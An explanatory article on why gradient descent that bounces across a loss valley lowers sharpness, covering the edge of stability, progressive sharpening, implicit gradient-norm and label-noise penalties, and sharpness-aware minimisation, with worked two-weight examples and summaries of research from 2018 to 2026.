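# How oscillating gradient descent lowers the curvature of the loss

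## Why bouncing across a valley lowers its curvature

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. A network computes its outputs from a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and the loss, L, is a single number that measures how far those outputs fall from the desired ones over the training data. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture a landscape of height L above a space with one dimension per weight. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes of this landscape, one for each weight, and it points straight uphill. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

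w → w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights. The learning rate η, which the person running the training picks, multiplies the gradient in every step. In this plain form, each step uses the entire training set, so the same starting weights always give the same path.

With a small learning rate, gradient descent moves smoothly downhill. With a larger one, it can overshoot the bottom of a narrow valley, land on the opposite wall, and keep bouncing between the walls while it moves slowly along the valley. The sideways motion averages out, but the bouncing also pushes the path lengthwise, towards stretches of the valley where the walls are less curved. This push is in the same direction on both walls, so it adds up. Averaged over the bounces, gradient descent moves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on curvature. The argument needs only calculus, and a loss with two weights is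 enough to show most of it.

### When a step is too long

Start with a single weight x and the parabola L(x) = ½Sx². Its slope at x is Sx, and its second derivative, the curvature, is S everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

x → x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

so every step multiplies x by the same factor. Take η = 0.1. If S = 5 the factor is 0.5, and x slides towards the bottom without crossing it. If S = 15 the factor is −0.5: each step overshoots, but the bounces shrink. At S = 20 the factor is exactly −1, and x jumps between two mirror-image points for ever. At S = 21 it is −1.1, and fifty steps make the bounce more than a hundred times wider.

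The stability limit is S = 2/η, where 1 − ηS = −1. Gradient descent on a parabola converges if S is below this limit and oscillates with exponentially growing amplitude if S is above it. A larger learning rate η lowers the limit.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight, and the curvature in the direction of a unit vector u is uᵀHu. A quadratic loss splits into separate parabolas along the eigenvectors of H, which are perpendicular, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures of those parabolas. The rule above applies to each parabola separately, so gradient descent on a quadratic oscillates with growing size when the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. This eigenvalue is called the sharpness, S, and is the curvature in the direction where the valley's walls are steepest.

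A neural network's loss is not a quadratic, and its Hessian changes from place to place. The rest of the argument depends on that.

### A valley with two weights

Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½yx² − ½y, with y positive.

At any fixed y, the loss is a parabola in x with curvature y. So x is the position across the valley, whose floor lies along x = 0, and y is both the position along the valley and the curvature of its walls there. The second term tilts the floor downhill toward larger y, where the valley is narrower. On the floor, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are y and 0, so the sharpness is y.

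The slope in x is yx and the slope in y is ½x² − ½. With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent is

x → (1 − 0.1y)x

y → y + 0.05(1 − x²)

and the stability limit is 20. The table gives the size of a single step from several places across the valley at y = 20.

| Position across the valley | Step in x | Step in y |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| x = ±½ | ∓1 | +0.0375 |
| x = ±1 | ∓2 | 0 |
| x = ±2 | ∓4 | −0.15 |
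| x = ±3 | ∓6 | −0.40 |

On the valley floor, y rises by 0.05 per step, and the curvature rises with it. At x = ±1, y doesn't change. At x = ±2, y falls by 0.15 per step, even though the floor slopes down toward larger y.

On a bouncing path that starts at x = 2, y = 20, the first step lands at x = −2, y = 19.85, and the second at x = 1.97, y = 19.70. The sideways moves, −4 and +3.97, nearly cancel, but the lengthwise moves, both −0.15, add up. This is because the slope across the valley contains x, which changes sign from one wall to the other, while the slope along the valley contains x², which keeps the same sign.

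Geometrically, the loss at x = ±2 is the height of the valley floor, −½y, plus the height of the wall above it, 2y. Reducing y by one unit raises the floor by ½ but lowers the wall by 2, so the loss falls by 1.5. Gradient descent therefore moves a point at x = ±2 back towards the wide end of the valley, where y is smaller, even though it would move a point on the floor at the same y the other way.

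Averaging the gradient over the two walls at x = a and x = −a cancels the x part and leaves a y part of ½a² − ½. On the floor at the centre, the y part is −½, so the bouncing adds ½a². The sharpness on the floor is y, so its gradient ∇S has the entries 0 and 1, and the extra term is ½a²∇S, which points towards higher curvature. Here a² is the oscillation variance σ², the time-averaged squared displacement from the centre. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the extra term moves the weights towards lower curvature.

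Bouncing makes the curvature lower than it would be otherwise, but the curvature can still rise. Bouncing between x = ½ and x = −½, for example, slows the rise from 0.05 to 0.0375 per step. With this particular valley floor, the curvature falls only when σ² exceeds 1, because the push from bouncing is then stronger than the floor's tilt.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions a valley of this form as the obvious simplest choice but prefers a slightly richer one, because this one lacks two features of real training. A path that starts at exactly x = 0 has no sideways slope to start it bouncing, so it keeps moving up past the limit; adding a small tilt in x prevents this. Adding a cubic term in x makes the fluctuations die down over time, as they tend to in deep learning. Leaving out these two terms doesn't affect the averaging.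 Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, use the same kind of valley plus a third weight, along which the loss falls steadily and the curvature stays constant. The loss can then keep falling even when the curvature stops the path from moving further along y.

### The same argument for any loss

The two-weight valley was built to make the algebra easy, but the term ½σ²∇S does not depend on its special shape. Write the weights at some step as c + δ, where c is the centre of the oscillation and δ is the displacement from it at that step. A Taylor expansion of the gradient around the centre gives

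∇L(c + δ) = ∇L(c) + Hδ + ½∇³L[δ, δ] + smaller terms

∇³L is the table of all third derivatives of the loss. Applying it to δ twice gives a vector whose entry for weight p is the sum of (∂³L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ∂wₚ)δᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights i and j. This term comes from expanding the loss to third order, one order further than is usual in the theory of gradient descent. The familiar explanation of the stability limit needs only the term Hδ, which makes the weights bounce between the valley's walls.

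Now average over the oscillation. The first term stays as it is. The second drops out, because δ averages to zero around its own centre. The third survives, because it contains products of displacements, and the averages of those products do not vanish. Together they form the oscillation covariance, Σ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of δᵢδⱼ. The result, in the form that Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give it, is

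average gradient ≈ ∇L + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. The gradient in front of them applies only to H, with Σ held constant.

When the weights oscillate in one direction u only, with variance σ², the bracket reduces to σ² times uᵀHu, the curvature in that direction. If u is also the steepest-walled direction, that curvature is the sharpness, and the formula becomes

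average gradient ≈ ∇L + ½σ²∇S

The second term is the implicit sharpness penalty. In one step it moves the weights by −½ησ²∇S, which changes the sharpness by about −½ησ²‖∇S‖², a quantity that is never positive. In the valley, with η = 0.1, σ² = 4 and ‖∇S‖ = 1, the penalty lowers the sharpness by 0.2 per step and the tilt of the floor raises it by 0.05. The net change is −0.15, which matches the table.

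The leftover term in an expansion of the slope is the gradient of the curvature because the order of differentiation does not matter. Differentiating the loss twice in x and then once in y gives the rate at which the curvature across the valley changes as one moves along it. Differentiating once in y and then twice in x gives the same third derivative, which is also how strongly the lengthwise slope bends as one moves sideways. So wherever the walls grow steeper along y, the slope in y, plotted against x, curves upwards, and its average over two points on either side of the centre is higher than its value at the centre. In the example, this third derivative equals 1 everywhere.

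For the sharpness one more step is necessary, since the steepest direction u may itself rotate as the weights move. To first order the rotation makes no difference. A small turn of a unit vector is perpendicular to the vector, and at an eigenvector such a turn leaves uᵀHu unchanged; u already maximises the curvature, and a maximum is flat. What remains is the change in H with u fixed, so that

∇S = ∇³L[u, u]

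Damian and colleagues state this as a lemma, with the condition that the largest eigenvalue be unique. The condition matters because the sharpness is the larger of the two eigenvalues where they cross, so it has a kink there and may have no gradient.

The covariance form still applies when several directions tie for steepest, because it doesn't single out one direction. Berthier illustrates this with a valley that has two steep directions, x₁ and x₂, and three weights along the floor, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The Hessian across the valley has y₁ and y₂ on its diagonal and y₃/√2 in both off-diagonal entries. According to the formula, oscillation in x₁ pushes y₁ down with strength ½Σ₁₁, and oscillation in x₂ pushes y₂ down with strength ½Σ₂₂. The covariance of the two oscillations pushes y₃ with strength Σ₁₂/√2, downwards if they tend to swing to the same side at the same time and upwards if they tend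 to swing to opposite sides. In general, the penalty falls on the curvature along the combinations of directions in which the weights move.

Bouncing does not lower the curvature of a purely quadratic loss, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. All third derivatives are zero and the gradient is linear in the weights, so its average over the bounces exactly equals its value at the centre. For example, if the valley is ½·20x² − ½y, the curvature across it is always 20 and the slope in y is −½ everywhere, so bouncing in x has no effect on movement along y. If the curvature of a quadratic exceeds 2/η, it stays there and the oscillation grows without limit. An analysis that approximates the loss by a quadratic at each point therefore predicts when bouncing starts, but not that it lowers the curvature.

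The accuracy of the averaged formula depends on the assumptions behind the averaging. Cohen and colleagues describe their reasoning as informal and don't specify the length of the averaging window. They assume that the oscillation is fast enough for the centre, the curvature and the direction u to hardly change during a few bounces, and they neglect displacements outside the steepest directions. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, averages over only two consecutive steps. If the centre is the midpoint of two successive positions, its next move is exactly −η times the mean of the gradients at those positions. Treating the positions as c + xu and c − xu makes every odd power of x cancel in this mean. The second- and fourth-derivative terms therefore disappear, and the first error after ½x²∇³L[u, u] is of order x⁴. The centre then moves downhill on what Marion calls a symmetrised loss, the average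 of the loss at the two ends of the bounce. For the valley this is ½(a² − 1)y, which slopes down towards the narrow end when a is below 1 and towards the wide end when a is above 1.

The calculation gives the form of the penalty but not its strength, which depends on σ². It assumes only that the displacements average to zero and that σ² is small enough for the expansion to work. In the valley, a σ² of 0.01 would change the tilt of the floor by one per cent, while a σ² of 4 would reverse it. Random noise in the gradients can set σ², and so can the instability that begins when the curvature passes 2/η. How much the bouncing matters in practice depends on which of them sets σ², and at what value.

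## What training runs showed between 2018 and 2021

Bouncing can only lower curvature if real training runs bounce, and the standard theory of optimisation gave a reason to expect that well-tuned ones don't. The reason is an inequality called the descent lemma. Suppose that the curvature is at most S in every direction, at every point on the straight line from w to w − η∇L. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

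L(w − η∇L) ≤ L(w) − η‖∇L‖² + ½η²S‖∇L‖² = L(w) − η(1 − ½ηS)‖∇L‖²

The term −η‖∇L‖² is the drop that the slope alone would produce, and ½η²S‖∇L‖² is the most that curvature can reduce it by. While S stays below 2/η, the drop is larger than this reduction, so the loss falls at every step. With η = 0.1, the guaranteed drop is 0.075‖∇L‖² at S = 5, 0.005‖∇L‖² at S = 19, and zero at S = 20. Above 20, the lemma no longer guarantees a drop, although the loss may still fall if the gradient points mostly in directions of low curvature.

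Many convergence proofs assume this bound on curvature, and the usual advice is to choose a learning rate no higher than 2/S, and ideally 1/S. Both imply that successful training stays inside the stable region, the set of weights where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Strictly inside this region, bouncing dies out, and the implicit sharpness penalty dies out with it.

### Bouncing, and minima that sit at the limit

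In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using plain, full-batch gradient descent. For each of the first 40 steps, they computed the loss at ten points on the line between the old weights and the new. From about step 15, the loss had a minimum between the two ends of the line. By about step 20, successive gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, while the minimum kept falling with each step. They concluded that the weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley, above a floor that sloped downward.

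Runs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method people use in practice, showed a looser version of the same behavior. SGD computes each gradient from a small random batch of training examples. These runs moved further from their starting point, 1.7 units in 40 steps compared with 1.4 for full-batch gradient descent, and passed over bumps in the valley floor.

A minimum between two successive positions doesn't place the sharpness at the limit, though, since on a parabola the overshooting already starts at 1/η.

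Wu, Ma and E reported the first sharpness values near 2/η in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, also from 2018. A network with more weights than it needs to fit its data has many minima with zero loss, and they asked which of these a given optimiser can settle at. They call a minimum linearly stable if a small displacement from it stays bounded when the optimiser runs on the quadratic approximation of the loss there. For gradient descent, this requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. They trained two small networks by full-batch gradient descent, one on 1,000 FashionMNIST pictures of clothing and one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. They ran each from five random starts until the loss was below 10⁻⁴. The table gives the average sharpness at the end.

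| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Stability explains why no run ended well above the limit, but not why nearly all of them ended very close to it. Much flatter minima exist, since runs with larger learning rates reached them. Wu and colleagues tentatively suggested that sharp minima might be far more numerous than flat ones.

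For SGD they found a stricter condition, because the curvature can differ from one training example to the next. Their toy loss averages two examples and has two minima, both with curvature 2. At one minimum each example has curvature 2. At the other the two examples have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. With η = 0.7 the limit is about 2.9, so gradient descent is stable at both. SGD picks one example per step, so at the uneven minimum it multiplies the displacement by 0.86 or by −1.66, and the squared displacement grows by a factor of 1.75 per step on average. In one dimension, with one example per step, stability requires

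(1 − ηS)² + η²s² ≤ 1

where s is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. Larger batches shrink the second term, and a full batch removes it. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) later found that even moderate batches bring SGD's threshold very close to 2/η.

### Sharpness rises during training

Measurements taken throughout training, not only at its end, offered another explanation for why the minima were so sharp. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues of several networks under SGD. These eigenvalues grew during the first epochs (passes through the data), peaked, and then levelled off or declined. With a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, the peak was lower and came earlier.

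They also compared the loss after steps of different lengths taken only along the direction of highest curvature. In a small convolutional network, a step twice as long as SGD's raised the loss by 2.1% on average and one four times as long raised it by 11.1%, while half and quarter steps each lowered it by about 2%. So SGD's own step was roughly the length at which moving in that direction stopped lowering the loss.

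In their most informative experiment, they continued one run normally from the weights at the end of epoch 4. In another run from the same weights, they removed the component of every step along the direction of highest curvature. The second run reached a similar loss in a sharper region. A third run, which moved only along that direction, found a flatter region but no lower loss. Motion across the valley therefore influences how sharp the path becomes, as the averaging argument requires. However, these runs used random batches, so the results don't show whether instability or noise caused the bouncing.

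Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) built a simple model of this pattern in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*. They assumed that sharpness increases whenever training is stable along the steepest direction and decreases whenever it isn't. In the model, training reaches a "break-even point", where the stability condition holds with equality, and sharpness never rises above its value there. For full-batch training, this point is S = 2/η. The model depends on the assumption that instability lowers sharpness, which they took from earlier observations and did not derive. In their SGD runs on CIFAR-10, the peak sharpness of a small network was 26.27 at η = 0.1 and 211.17 at η = 0.01. These peaks are above the full-batch limits of 20 and 200, although the model predicts that SGD peaks fall below them. The comparison is rough because the team estimated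 sharpness from about a twentieth of the training images.

A year later, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) reported full-batch experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a learning rate so small that the sharpness stayed below the limit of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. They named this tendency progressive sharpening. When they trained a larger VGG network along the gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows in the limit of very small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

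Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness also tends to drop at the end of training, because this loss has little curvature once the network assigns high probability to the correct classes. Nobody has explained why sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues said in 2021 that they did not know, and the later paper on central flows still describes progressive sharpening as theoretically unexplained. Progressive sharpening does account for the table above. Sharpness rose in each run until it reached the limit or, for FashionMNIST at η = 0.01, until training ended.

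### What happens above the limit

On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges above the limit. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that networks can avoid diverging even when training starts above the limit. They measured curvature with λ, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. In wide networks, λ behaves much like the sharpness.

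Their simplest model has two layers of n weights each, v₁ and v₂, an output f = v₁·v₂/√n, a target output of 0 and a loss of ½f². Its curvature is λ = (‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖²)/n, and one step of gradient descent gives, with no approximation,

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ − (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ)

While f is small, λ hardly changes and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ, as on a parabola. If ηλ is between 2 and 4, f flips sign and grows. Each step also lowers λ in proportion to f², regardless of f's sign, so the growing oscillation eventually reduces the curvature. With η = 1, n = 1,000 and starting values λ = 3 and f = 1, the next seven values of f are −2.0, 4.0, −7.9, 15.1, −25.5, 25.9 and −3.3. λ falls only to 2.92 over the first four steps, then to 2.67, 1.80 and 0.32 over the next three. The loss rises more than six-hundredfold before it drops sharply, and training then converges smoothly.

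This is the same push as in the two-weight valley. On the floor of the model's valley, ‖∇S‖² is 4λ/n, and an output of f corresponds to a squared displacement σ² of f²/λ. The formula −½ησ²‖∇S‖² therefore gives a change in λ of −2ηf²/n, which matches the exact update at ηλ = 2. If ηλ starts above 4, each bounce raises λ instead, and training diverges.

In real networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues found the predicted jump in a fully connected network on handwritten digits and in a Wide ResNet, a large image network, on CIFAR-10. With a learning rate η above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the curvature λ fell below 2/η. Networks with the common ReLU activation could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the maximum the model predicted. Below 2/λ₀, λ stayed constant in the early part of training. This need not conflict with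 progressive sharpening, which is weak in wide networks trained with squared-error loss, as these were.

Most runs start with the sharpness below the limit of 2/η and then rise to it. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained their two-hidden-layer network with η = 0.01 and examined what happened when the sharpness crossed 200. The weights began to bounce along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic approximation predicts. For about 200 steps the bounces were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss spiked. In 2018, Jastrzębski's team had similarly seen accuracy drop suddenly after the sharpness grew in a full-batch run on about 2,500 images, and had described the training as unstable. In the 2021 runs, the loss came back down and kept falling over the long term, with many short-term rises. The sharpness stopped climbing and hovered at or just above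 2/η for the rest of training.

This phase is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues reproduced it in eleven small architectures with two losses, in a Transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The second, third and further eigenvalues of the Hessian also rose until they levelled off near 2/η. The gap between the sharpness and 2/η was visible with cross-entropy but minuscule with squared error.

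The team tested whether the sharpness had stopped rising because the network had no sharper regions left to reach. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled at 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. Training therefore still tended to increase the sharpness, and something about the larger learning rate had been holding it back. The oscillations were limiting the sharpness through a feedback loop that researchers worked out in 2022.

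A learning rate small enough to avoid this instability would make training much slower. For the VGG network whose sharpness reached 2,227.6, the learning rate would have to stay below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. It took 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the sharpness limit for stability is 12.5. The textbook rule of resetting η to 1/S at every step, where S is the current sharpness, performed clearly worse than a fixed learning rate of one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often increased the loss. At least in full-batch training of standard networks, gradient descent does not stay inside the stable region at any practical learning rate.

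During SGD, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and when it does, no simple formula predicts that value from the learning rate and batch size.

### The gradient-norm penalty

There was already a theory of how large steps might favour flat regions, and it involved no bouncing. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, started from the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow. If the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L for a time η, a Taylor expansion puts them at

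w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + smaller terms

A step of gradient descent lands at w − η∇L, so it differs from the flow by about ½η²H∇L. Adding −½ηH∇L to the velocity of the flow cancels this difference. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is simply the gradient flow of a modified loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The error per step shrinks from order η² to order η³. To this accuracy, gradient descent therefore behaves as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty grows with the learning rate. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same method, backward error analysis, to SGD with small finite learning rates.

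Barrett and Dherin noted that the approximation holds only up to some maximum learning rate. They could not calculate this maximum in general, but argued from their experiments that the valid range overlaps substantially with the rates people use. But the expansion is really in powers of ηS, which is about 2 at the edge of stability. To illustrate the problem, the table gives the factor by which each method multiplies x in one step on the parabola ½Sx².

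| ηS | Gradient descent, 1 − ηS | Gradient flow, e^(−ηS) | Flow with the penalty, e^(−ηS − ½(ηS)²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 |

At ηS = 0.1, the correction is very accurate. At ηS = 2, gradient descent oscillates at constant amplitude, while the corrected flow removes 98% of the displacement in one step, which makes it even less accurate than the uncorrected flow.

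Adding more terms to the flow doesn't fix its mismatch with gradient descent. An exact match would need the exponent ln(1 − ηS), whose series −ηS − ½(ηS)² − ⅓(ηS)³ − … diverges once ηS reaches 1. Beyond that point, 1 − ηS is negative and has no real logarithm. A smooth one-dimensional flow comes to rest at x = 0 and can't pass through it, so it can't switch sides at every step as gradient descent does.

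The corrected flow doesn't bounce, so it also lacks the push that lowers curvature. In the two-weight valley from the previous section, ‖∇L‖² is ¼ everywhere on the floor, so the penalty has no slope along it. The corrected flow therefore keeps climbing past the limit at y = 20.

In an appendix to their central-flow paper, Cohen and colleagues tested this by running gradient descent, the plain gradient flow and the penalised flow on a convolutional network trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. While the sharpness was below 200, the penalised flow stayed visibly closer to gradient descent, but the plain flow was already close. After the sharpness reached 200, both flows drifted far from gradient descent. Nearly all of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow developed in this second phase. They also report that the complex-valued flow that Rosca and colleagues proposed in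 2023 can oscillate but still fails to track gradient descent's long-term path in this phase.

Adding the gradient-norm penalty to the loss explicitly often produced networks that did better on new data. This had seemed to be evidence in favour of the penalty, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the explicit penalty also makes the weights start bouncing at a lower sharpness. With a penalty of (τ/4)‖∇L‖², a step on the parabola multiplies x by 1 − ηS − ½ητS², which reaches −1 at a sharpness below 2/η. For η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit falls from 200 to 78, and in their experiment the sharpness levelled off at about 78. Any benefit may therefore come from the earlier bouncing, which holds the curvature lower, and not from the penalty on slopes. They offer this as a hypothesis about the earlier results, since their experiment measured sharpness and not performance on new data.

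## Displacement supplied by noise or by design, from 2019

The averaging argument requires the weights to swing from side to side, but the cause doesn't matter. In the argument's first use, in 2019, the learning rate was small and training was stable. Random errors in the training labels moved the weights sideways.

### Random errors in the labels

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with squared error and fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. An example with the label 3 might be given the label 3.1 at one step and 2.9 at the next. No setting of the weights fits both, so the noise keeps producing nonzero gradients. Without the noise, SGD stops moving once it fits every label exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero.

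A network with more weights than it needs has a whole surface of weights with zero training error, which is the valley floor in this problem. Blanc and colleagues proved that a point on this floor attracts SGD with label noise only if it is a local minimum, among the points of the floor, of

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i, and n is the number of examples. If the loss is half the mean squared error, this sum equals the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit. The trace, tr H, is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so label noise drives the weights towards places where the total curvature is low.

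In one experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without noise but fell to zero with it, over a much longer time that was inversely proportional to η². In another experiment, a small network fitted points on a curve. With label noise, its training error came close to zero long before the fitted curve straightened out, to a length of about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without noise.

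The effect disappeared, in theory and in practice, for ReLU networks with only one layer of trainable weights. The averaging argument explains this, because the output of such a network is linear or piecewise linear in its trainable weights. The squared error is therefore quadratic within each piece, and bouncing doesn't lower the curvature of a quadratic.

### Why the penalty falls on the trace

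Take one direction in which the floor has curvature λ, and let x be the displacement from the floor. Each step pulls x back and adds some noise ξ:

x → (1 − ηλ)x − ηξ

An error ε in the label of example i changes that example's gradient by −ε∇f(xᵢ). The variance of this change along the chosen direction is the variance of ε times the mean squared slope of the output in that direction. At a perfect fit, that mean squared slope is exactly the curvature λ. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the batch size, so ξ has variance νλ, where ν is the label-noise variance divided by the batch size. The oscillation variance σ² stops changing when

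σ² = (1 − ηλ)²σ² + η²νλ

which gives

σ² = ην/(2 − ηλ)

In directions of higher curvature, the gradient pulls the weights back harder, but the noise is also larger, and for small ηλ the two effects cancel. With η = 0.1 and ν = 1, the variance depends on the curvature as follows:

| Curvature λ | Oscillation variance σ² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 1.0 |

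When ηλ is small in every direction, the variance is about ην/2 in all the curved directions. Putting this into the averaged gradient's extra term, ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩, gives (ην/4)∇tr H. The penalty is therefore (ην/4) tr H. Lowering an eigenvalue from 10 to 9 reduces it by as much as lowering one from 2 to 1.

Larger steps break this evenness. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, derived the penalty for any learning rate below the stability limit:

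−(ν/2) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = (ην/4) Σᵢ (λᵢ + ηλᵢ²/4 + η²λᵢ³/12 + …)

The first term is the trace, and the later terms put extra weight on the large eigenvalues. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, the variance in the steepest direction grows without bound, and the penalty depends increasingly on the sharpness alone. Their proof doesn't extend to that limit, since it requires the learning rate to stay a fixed margin below it.

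The penalty is weak when the steps are small. With η = 0.1 and ν = 1, σ² is about 0.05 in directions of low curvature. In the two-weight valley of the first section, a variance of 1 was needed to cancel the tilt of the floor, so this noise would change the tilt by only about 5%. The label-noise results therefore apply to floors that are already level, where the loss is near zero and even a weak push determines which way the weights move. The push moves the weights a distance proportional to η² per step, so crossing a given distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps, which matches the slow second phase in the matrix experiment.

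The 2019 theorem shows that SGD leaves a point that isn't a minimum of the penalty, but it covers SGD's motion only over a distance of about η^0.4. Damian, Ma and Lee extended the analysis to the whole trajectory. They assumed that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, that the loss near its minima isn't too flat, and that training starts near zero loss. They split the trajectory into gradient descent on the loss plus the penalty, an oscillation with mean zero, and a small remainder. They showed that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of the penalised loss after a number of steps polynomial in the desired accuracy. Li, Wang and Arora, in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), also analysed the whole trajectory. They let the learning rate go to zero while the number of steps grew as 1/η², and obtained a differential equation for the motion along the set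 of minima. Their equation also allows other kinds of noise.

### When some outputs are noisier than others

The derivation used the same ν for every direction. That is correct for a network with a single output, which is the case the 2019 and 2021 theorems cover. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), Xu, Beneventano and colleagues argue that with several outputs, SGD has no general preference for flatness.

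Their model is a deep linear network, a chain of D matrices that multiply the input, trained on labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. Doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged but alters the curvature, so the valley floor contains points of arbitrarily high curvature. Xu and colleagues do not solve the motion of SGD itself. They start from the gradient-norm penalty in its minibatch form,

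L + (η/4) × (average of ‖g_B‖² over batches)

where g_B is the gradient on batch B, and they find the minima exactly in the limit of small η. All these minima have the same trace, whatever the starting weights. It is the lowest possible trace if the label noise has the same variance in every output and is uncorrelated between them. If the noise is uneven, the trace can be arbitrarily large. It grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance.

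Nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer, also reached sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise in sharpness, which confirms that batch noise was causing it.

This result looks like a counterexample to the averaging argument, but the argument predicts it. Suppose that each curved direction belongs to one output and has its own noise factor νᵢ. For small steps the variance in that direction is ηνᵢ/2, and the penalty becomes

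(η/4) Σᵢ νᵢλᵢ

The gradient-norm term also equals this on the floor, because νᵢλᵢ is the variance of the batch gradient in direction i. If two curvatures trade off along the floor so that λ₁λ₂ = 100, with ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0.01, the penalty is smallest at λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 100, where the trace is 101. The flattest point, with both curvatures at 10, has a trace of 20 but a penalty five times as large. The noise therefore lowers the curvature in the direction where it moves the weights more, while the curvature in the less noisy direction rises.

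Whether SGD prefers flat minima therefore depends on the covariance of the noise as well as on the loss. At the edge of stability, most of the motion is along the steepest direction, so it does penalize the sharpness. Xu and colleagues say that their framework can't explain this regime, and that very large learning rates might suppress the tendency towards sharp solutions.

### Displacing the weights on purpose

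Some training methods create the displacement by design. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient at a point a fixed distance uphill from the current weights, then uses it to update those weights. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet showed in 2022 that this method bounces across ravines and drifts towards wider ones.

A parabola with curvature S shows why the bouncing never stops. For positive x, one step gives

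x → x − ηS(x + r)

and for negative x the sign of r flips. The weights settle into jumping between a and −a, with

a = ηSr/(2 − ηS)

This cycle is stable at any learning rate below 2/S, where plain gradient descent would converge. The averaging uses the displacement of the points where the method computes its gradients, which lie at a distance of a + r = 2r/(2 − ηS) from the centre. The implicit sharpness penalty is therefore ½(2r/(2 − ηS))²∇S, which tends to ½r²∇S for small steps, so the distance r directly sets its strength.

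In the two-weight valley with η = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the method computes its gradients almost exactly at x = ±1 once the curvature reaches 10. The lengthwise slope is zero at those points, so the curvature stops rising at half the stability limit of 20. With several curved directions, the cycle lies along the steepest one, so the penalty acts on the top eigenvalue, whereas with label noise it acts on the trace.

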